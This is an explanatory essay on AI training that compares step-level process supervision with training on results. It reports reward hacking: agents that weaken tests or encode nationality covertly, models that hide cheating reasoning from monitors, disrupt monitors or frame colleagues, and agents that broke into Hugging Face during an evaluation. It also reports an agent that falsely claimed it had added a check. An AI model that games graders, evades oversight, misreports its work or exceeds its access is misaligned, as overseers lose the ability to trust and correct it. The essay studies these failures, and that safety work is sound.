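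One of the harder tasks was to rebuild a database tool, with a working copy of the original for comparison. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped once its own checks passed, although its program passed only 47% of the hidden tests. Subagents raised this to 77%, but a single agent reached 75% when Lyu and colleagues told it to explore everything the original could do before starting. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone. Much of the gap between passing the agent's own checks and passing the hidden tests therefore came from checking too little, and newer models check more without being told. Most projects, though, have no finished original to check against.

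These studies show that work can pass its local checks and still fail as a whole. The gap between local and overall success varies widely with the task and with who keeps track of the whole. None of the studies trained agents on step ratings, so they don't show how much short-sighted training would widen or narrow that gap.

### Rating the plan and the joins

Defenders of step ratings can reply that planning a project and checking that its parts fit together are also work, so a developer can treat them as steps for the supervisor to rate. Ought already treats dividing a task as one more subtask.

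This works when somebody can state briefly what has to match. In Muku's invoice task, the second agent learned about the new field in advance from a plan. With Claude Opus 4.8, the merged program worked in all 15 runs with the plan and in none of the 15 without it. A vague warning that a teammate might be editing a file didn't help in any run. In the Django tasks, a short message describing the finished change prevented the clash in 82% of runs.

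In both experiments, though, the researchers supplied the overall view themselves. Muku, who also built the planning tool, specified by hand what each agent would change and what it relied on. Xia and colleagues generated their messages from changes they had scripted.

Agents that had to decide for themselves what to tell each other did worse. Messages in *CooperBench* reduced merge conflicts but didn't make success more likely. In one case, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use. In another, an agent promised to add a check and later said it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged program. A supervisor who rated only the conversation could easily have approved both exchanges.

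In the example with twenty subtasks, catching and fixing nine out of ten clashes would raise the chance of success from 0.26 to 0.61. That could take up to 190 extra checks, which would cover only the requirements someone had thought of. Checking each change to the price service against its author's instructions would reveal nothing wrong. The supervisor would have to ask what the cache now requires of every other part of the program.

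With a credit horizon of one step, a high rating for such a check reinforces good checking but doesn't teach the agent to write parts that fit. Using the verdict to rate those parts as well would bring the method closer to training on results.

The supervisor also needs a way to judge the finished whole. Running a merged program is often easy, and the coding studies measured success that way. For a policy plan or a medical review, the supervisor may only be able to read the combined work, and then has to understand all of it. Rating the whole work puts that supervisor in the same position as Byrnes's auditor, but with more to read.

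Plans are even harder to judge because there is nothing to run yet. When a project resembles earlier ones, people know which parts usually depend on one another, and a supervisor can check the plan against that experience. In an unfamiliar project, the team may discover halfway through that what it thought was a laser problem is an algorithm problem. The agent can then propose a new plan, but to rate it, the supervisor needs to understand what the agent has learned since making the old one.

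## How results return to training, and gaming with them

The obvious remedy for an agent that takes sensible steps but delivers broken work is to reward it when the work succeeds. Critics of process supervision think this makes the method unstable, because each failure gives developers a reason to train on results, which brings back gaming. Ought shared this worry, and its 2022 case for supervising steps explains why developers might give the method up.

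### The pull of the final score

Ought's search engine, for example, has separate parts for judging authors and pages. A developer who measures users' satisfaction can almost always raise it by training both parts together on that measure (end-to-end training). Each part then learns to do whatever increases satisfaction. The part that judges authors might begin to favour those who sound confident, and eventually nobody can work out what either part does by examining it alone.

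Ought also thought supervising steps went against the trend in machine learning. Early systems for recognising images and processing language had hand-designed structures, and developers replaced them with end-to-end systems that did much better on standard benchmarks. In 2022, DeepMind and OpenAI had better tools for reinforcement learning on results than for collecting feedback on steps, and Ought thought they tended to train on results even where that worked worse. DeepSeek's later decision to train R1 on final answers fits this pattern.

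Ought hoped that an advanced system made of understandable parts could stay that way by checking proposed changes to itself and rejecting any that left a part without a clear job of its own. Ought admitted that this would protect only systems already built from such parts, and only if there is a fairly sharp line between parts with a clear job and parts without one. It added that future norms and laws, perhaps like existing ones on algorithmic transparency, might help.

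A commenter on the post asked why anyone would build in such a check, since a system's maintainers want better results and the check would get in their way. Another commenter answered that maintainers also worry about situations the training didn't cover, where a system trained only on results may misbehave. That is a reason for caution, but maintainers could instead collect more varied training data and keep training on results.

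The commenter who raised the objection thought companies might choose modular systems for their lower cost instead. To control a robot arm, a company could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, or combine a general vision network with a general action network. Combining them is cheaper if many products share the cost of training the general networks. But their makers could still train each network on results, so the steps of a modular system might still be unsupervised.

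A developer's own measurements can also push them back toward training on results. In MONA's coding task, a developer without the held-out tests would have seen that MONA scored lower, but not that it prevented gaming. This seems a better reason to expect instability than the history of image recognition, because it applies most to tasks whose results developers can't measure well, which are also the tasks where step ratings can help most.

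The research organization Ought argued that if early advanced systems went wrong, people would see why supervising the process was better. They would then probably switch to it for the most important uses, provided somebody had worked out how to do it by then.

### Six ways to arrive at approval

Results can also return to training without anybody deciding to train on them, because the supervisor has to base approval on something, and that can include results. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to determine approval, roughly from safest to least safe. All six can keep the credit horizon at one step.

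| How the supervisor arrives at approval | What the agent can gain from |
|---|---|
| Predicts how the supervisor would finish the task after this step | Making the step look useful for the supervisor's own plan |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | Making the step look useful for the agent's later work |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | Tricks that the predictor expects to score well, even if the supervisor can't see why |
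| Finishes the task in a simulator, or in reality, and uses the score | Nudging the supervisor into completing a trick unawares |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator and judges the consequences | Any trick that works in the simulator |
| Has the agent finish the task in reality and calculates approval from the final reward | Everything that ordinary training rewards |

Supervisors who predict a step's results themselves reward the step only if they think they can see how it will help. The agent may exaggerate a step's value, but it gains nothing from a trick that the supervisor doesn't expect to work. MONA's main experiments used supervisors of this kind, who rated each step's usefulness assuming the agent would continue.

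A stronger predictor can foresee more, including tricks, as Filan and Lindner noted of prediction markets. In the loan task, traders might notice that the agent's summary secretly conveys the applicant's nationality, and so correctly bet on a high reward. The supervisor would see only the high price. A research team could cause the same problem if the supervisor asked it to predict the agent's score rather than to judge whether the agent was doing what the developer wanted.

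A supervisor who finishes the task personally won't carry out a trick that requires deliberate cheating, but may complete another kind by accident. Suppose the research agent from the earlier example collects sources selectively and the supervisor writes an honest report from them. Nobody meant to mislead anyone, but the report is confident and tidy and gets full marks, so the agent earns high approval for its choice of sources.

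Letting the agent finish the task in a perfect simulator creates much the same incentives as ordinary training. Real simulators leave things out, which helps a little because the agent can't learn tricks that depend on what is missing. Farquhar and colleagues remark that a developer might as well use ordinary reinforcement learning inside the simulator. Replaying the task in reality and copying the usual calculation has no benefit.

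This ranking rests mostly on reasoning, and the researchers who proposed it left others to test it in a realistic setting. Heath built software for comparing supervisors in Camera Dropbox, including perfect, noisy, deliberately flawed and learned ones, but left both kinds of simulated outcome for later work. Heath also gives an example of what a developer loses at the safe end. A supervisor who approves experiments because they produce statistically significant results brings back the pressure that leads scientists to false discoveries. A supervisor who checks only whether the experimenter followed a preregistered plan may restrict the agent too much for it to discover anything.

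### Trial runs with a frozen model

Farquhar and colleagues tested one way of letting results affect approval. In the loan task, they kept the credit horizon at one step but had a frozen model, which the training didn't change, read the agent's summary and make the decision. They then used the score for that decision as the approval for the summary.

This setup prevents the agent from leaving messages for its future self, because a different model finishes the task and never learns to look for them. But the gaming quickly came back. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model reacted to the tone as any reader might. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the decisions changed too.

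Two summaries from an ordinary agent in the same task show how tone can do this. The applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described a Welsh woman, the agent called this a very low debt-to-income ratio. When it described an English woman with the same finances, the agent wrote that they left very little disposable income and needed careful consideration. The agent did not mention nationality as a reason in either summary.

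Step labels computed from the success of later attempts have the same weakness. Farquhar and colleagues say their rule against observing consequences excludes several published methods of producing such labels.

Suppose an agent has to repair a program, and each step is labeled by the share of continuations from it that pass the program's tests. In this invented example, 60% pass after an honest first step and 90% pass after one that quietly weakens the tests. The step that weakens the tests gets the higher label, and training reinforces it even with a credit horizon of one step. Such labels do much less harm when the answer key is sound and the agent can't change it, as in school arithmetic.

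A developer can train a process reward model on these result-based labels and then use it to score new steps without running the task to the end. The agent's training code then contains no results, so it is easy to overlook that the reward model depends on them, and another team that reuses the model may not know how its labels were made.

### Looking back before rating

In Ngo's semi-myopia, the supervisor watches a whole attempt before rating each step, so the ratings can openly take results into account. Ngo found this interesting because it recovers some of the competence lost by supervising steps rather than results.

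Supervisors can also use hindsight to detect manipulation. In Ngo's example, an agent's plan changes a great deal once the supervisor starts paying more attention. This suggests the original plan was manipulative, and the supervisor could go back and give it a lower score.

But hindsight doesn't help against manipulation that succeeds, as Ngo had pointed out to Shah. Shah replied that a developer who fears manipulation over a certain number of steps shouldn't wait that many steps before rating. This is sensible, but nobody knows in advance how many steps the shortest successful trick will take, which is also a problem for a credit horizon of several steps.

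Researchers have proposed hindsight as a remedy for sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. Raters see a simulation of what happens after the user follows the advice, so a pleasant but harmful answer no longer looks good. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA doesn't solve sycophancy, because a model can be sycophantic in a single reply. They would still rather keep the supervisor from seeing outcomes and deal with sycophancy by other means, because showing outcomes could let the model learn tricks that take several steps. Developers have less reason to worry about such tricks in a chatbot that only answers questions than in an agent that works for days.

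Supervisors also learn from one project to the next. In the research example, the supervisor rated representative sources 0.8 and selective ones 0.7, but the resulting reports scored 0.6 and 1.0 respectively. Suppose the supervisor reads the score after each project and moves the rating for that kind of source a tenth of the way towards it. After three reports from each kind, selective sources are rated 0.78 and representative ones 0.75. Short-sighted training now favours selective sources, although nobody has changed the training code or the rule that the supervisor rates each choice before seeing the report.

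Hiding all scores from supervisors would prevent this drift, but then they would never learn that the unfamiliar archive, which they rated only 0.5, holds the records that settle the question. It might be better to let them learn reasons but not scores. A supervisor who finds out what is in the archive can approve of it next time for a reason that someone can check. A busy supervisor could easily mistake "selective sources get full marks" for such a reason.

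### What training on results has produced

Since 2025, researchers have reported a good deal of gaming by models trained on results. These reports differ in how well they show that the training caused it.

OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for visible reasoning about cheating, while still rewarding results, could teach it to hide the reasoning and go on cheating. OpenAI compared this model with one that received no such penalty, which shows the penalty's effect. It didn't train a model without rewarding results, so the experiment doesn't show how much cheating would have remained without that reward.

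In November 2025 Anthropic reported that models that had learned to game coding tasks in its training also behaved badly in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at the UK's AI Security Institute with four openly available models. They trained the models on programming problems whose tests had three known weaknesses and, for comparison, ran the same training with the weaknesses removed.

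In one version, the instructions described the weaknesses and told the models not to exploit them. All four models still learned to exploit them in most runs. In separate tests, most of the four became more likely than the comparison models to disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague, but the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, barely changed.

In another version, the models first learned about the weaknesses from about 70,000 synthetic documents. Two of the four models then learned to exploit those weaknesses. The smaller of the two, Olmo 7B, framed a colleague in 65% of tests after one run and 39% after another. But its comparison model had also drifted towards bad behaviour, and the documents had already made two of the four models worse before reinforcement learning began.

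Golechha and colleagues conclude that the models gamed tasks consistently but showed wider misalignment only inconsistently. Other researchers trained two large open models by reinforcement learning alone, on a more varied set of tasks that could be gamed. Those models often gamed new tasks too but showed almost no wider misalignment.

The comparison runs also rewarded results, so where the models that could cheat turned out worse, the likely cause was the rewarded cheating rather than the use of results. A shorter credit horizon might not have helped. If an agent can defeat the tests and submit its program in a single step, and the test result is the reward for that step, training with a short horizon also reinforces the cheating.

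The best evidence on motives comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They tested whether a model does what it thinks its grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else. They took several versions of a model saved during a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, and made two copies of each.

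One copy of the model was trained on synthetic documents in which graders prefer a certain coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite one. The other copy was trained on documents with the two preferences reversed. If the first copy then uses the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 40% (invented figures), the "grader gap" is 30 percentage points. The gap grew between the early and late versions of the model. When the documents instead gave opposite preferences to two authorities other than graders, the gap stayed fairly flat and close to zero.

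The change also affected honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without that tool. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more in the late version than in the early one. To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a copy of GPT-OSS-120B that other researchers had trained to game its tasks. The gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

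This tendency grew during reinforcement learning. The study doesn't show that rewarding results caused this, because it had no model trained on step ratings for comparison. Approval is also a kind of grade, and an agent trained on it might learn to seek approval in the same way, which is close to what Byrnes fears.

In the most serious incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning and actions. It found that about 700 agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to do as intended, and they were looking for a general way to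 get a passing score.

METR didn't investigate earlier incidents in training, so its findings describe the agents' motives but not where those motives came from. OpenAI did examine the training in its own technical report on the incident, and found cases in which agents had been rewarded for cheating and so became more likely to cheat again. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to access the original and copied it. Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

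This is good evidence that rewarding results reinforced cheating, but weaker evidence that it caused the break-in. OpenAI blames an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages that drew in other agents. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The Decoder reports that METR has called on AI companies to investigate how training and deployment give rise to the motives behind such incidents.

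### Whether a little outcome training is safe

Ought didn't think process supervision had to be pure. It expected things to be in good shape if most systems are largely process-based, with small amounts of training on results, by the time AI transforms society. Some researchers also see this as a matter of degree. They want developers to minimize opaque end-to-end training and add training on results where that is relatively safe.

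How much of a later reward can safely count towards an earlier step depends on how strongly the supervisor prefers the honest step. In the research example, the agent gains by choosing the selective sources only if more than 25% of the report's score counts towards that choice. The limit is much lower with the invented scores for MONA's coding task. Trivial tests lower the agent's first reward by 0.02 and raise its second by 0.3. The agent already gains from writing them when only 7% of the second reward counts towards the first step, because 0.07 × 0.3 is 0.021. A developer who doesn't know how strong the supervisor's preference is can't tell whether a small weight is safe.

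Others hold that developers can use either kind of supervision alone but shouldn't mix them. OpenAI found in 2025 that if one part of the training rewards results and another penalises suspicious reasoning, the agent can satisfy both by cheating without revealing it in its reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues draw the same lesson from the loan task, and advise developers who train against a monitor not to pass credit back over the whole task unless they are willing to tolerate hidden reasoning.

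One proposal for keeping the two apart lets the agent reason privately before each step. The supervisor rates only the step, and no credit passes between steps. A monitor reads the private reasoning for signs of gaming, but training puts no pressure on the agent to make that reasoning look good. This might catch an agent that plans to mislead its supervisor, as long as the agent needs to write such plans down.

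The order of training may matter as well. In Camera Dropbox, a network that had already learned to block the camera stopped doing so after short-sighted training with perfect approval, so a developer might hope to train on results first and remove bad habits afterwards. But Højmark and colleagues warn that training a reward-seeking model not to misbehave may change only its beliefs about what graders reward. It would then look the same as a well-behaved model whenever it thought a grader was watching.

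Developers can also use results without training on them, as Farquhar and colleagues did with their held-out tests. But choosing between agents by their results is a weak form of training on them. Suppose a developer trains 20 agents on approval alone, and each has a 5% chance of happening to learn a trick that games the results and earns the top score. If the developer releases the agent with the best results, there is a 64% chance that it uses the trick. If the developer only discards the worse half and picks at random from the rest, the chance is about 10%.

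Redesign raises a similar problem. A developer who sees poor results can improve the supervisor's understanding by finding the faulty step and explaining what was wrong with it. If the developer instead keeps adjusting the supervisor's instructions until the scores go up, the process is still a search for high scores, as reinforcement learning is, though it is much slower and gives people more chances to notice a trick.

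Ought thought that trouble like the Hugging Face incident would lead developers to supervise the process. OpenAI's planned changes to reinforcement learning include wider use of reward models that penalise unsafe behaviour, training in honesty, and thresholds for stepping in when a run goes wrong. It has also extended its monitoring of written reasoning to training runs. The planned changes don't include a shorter credit horizon, though the list may not cover everything OpenAI does and doesn't describe other developers, and MONA's developers had advised improving monitoring first. But these measures add checks to training on results without replacing it.
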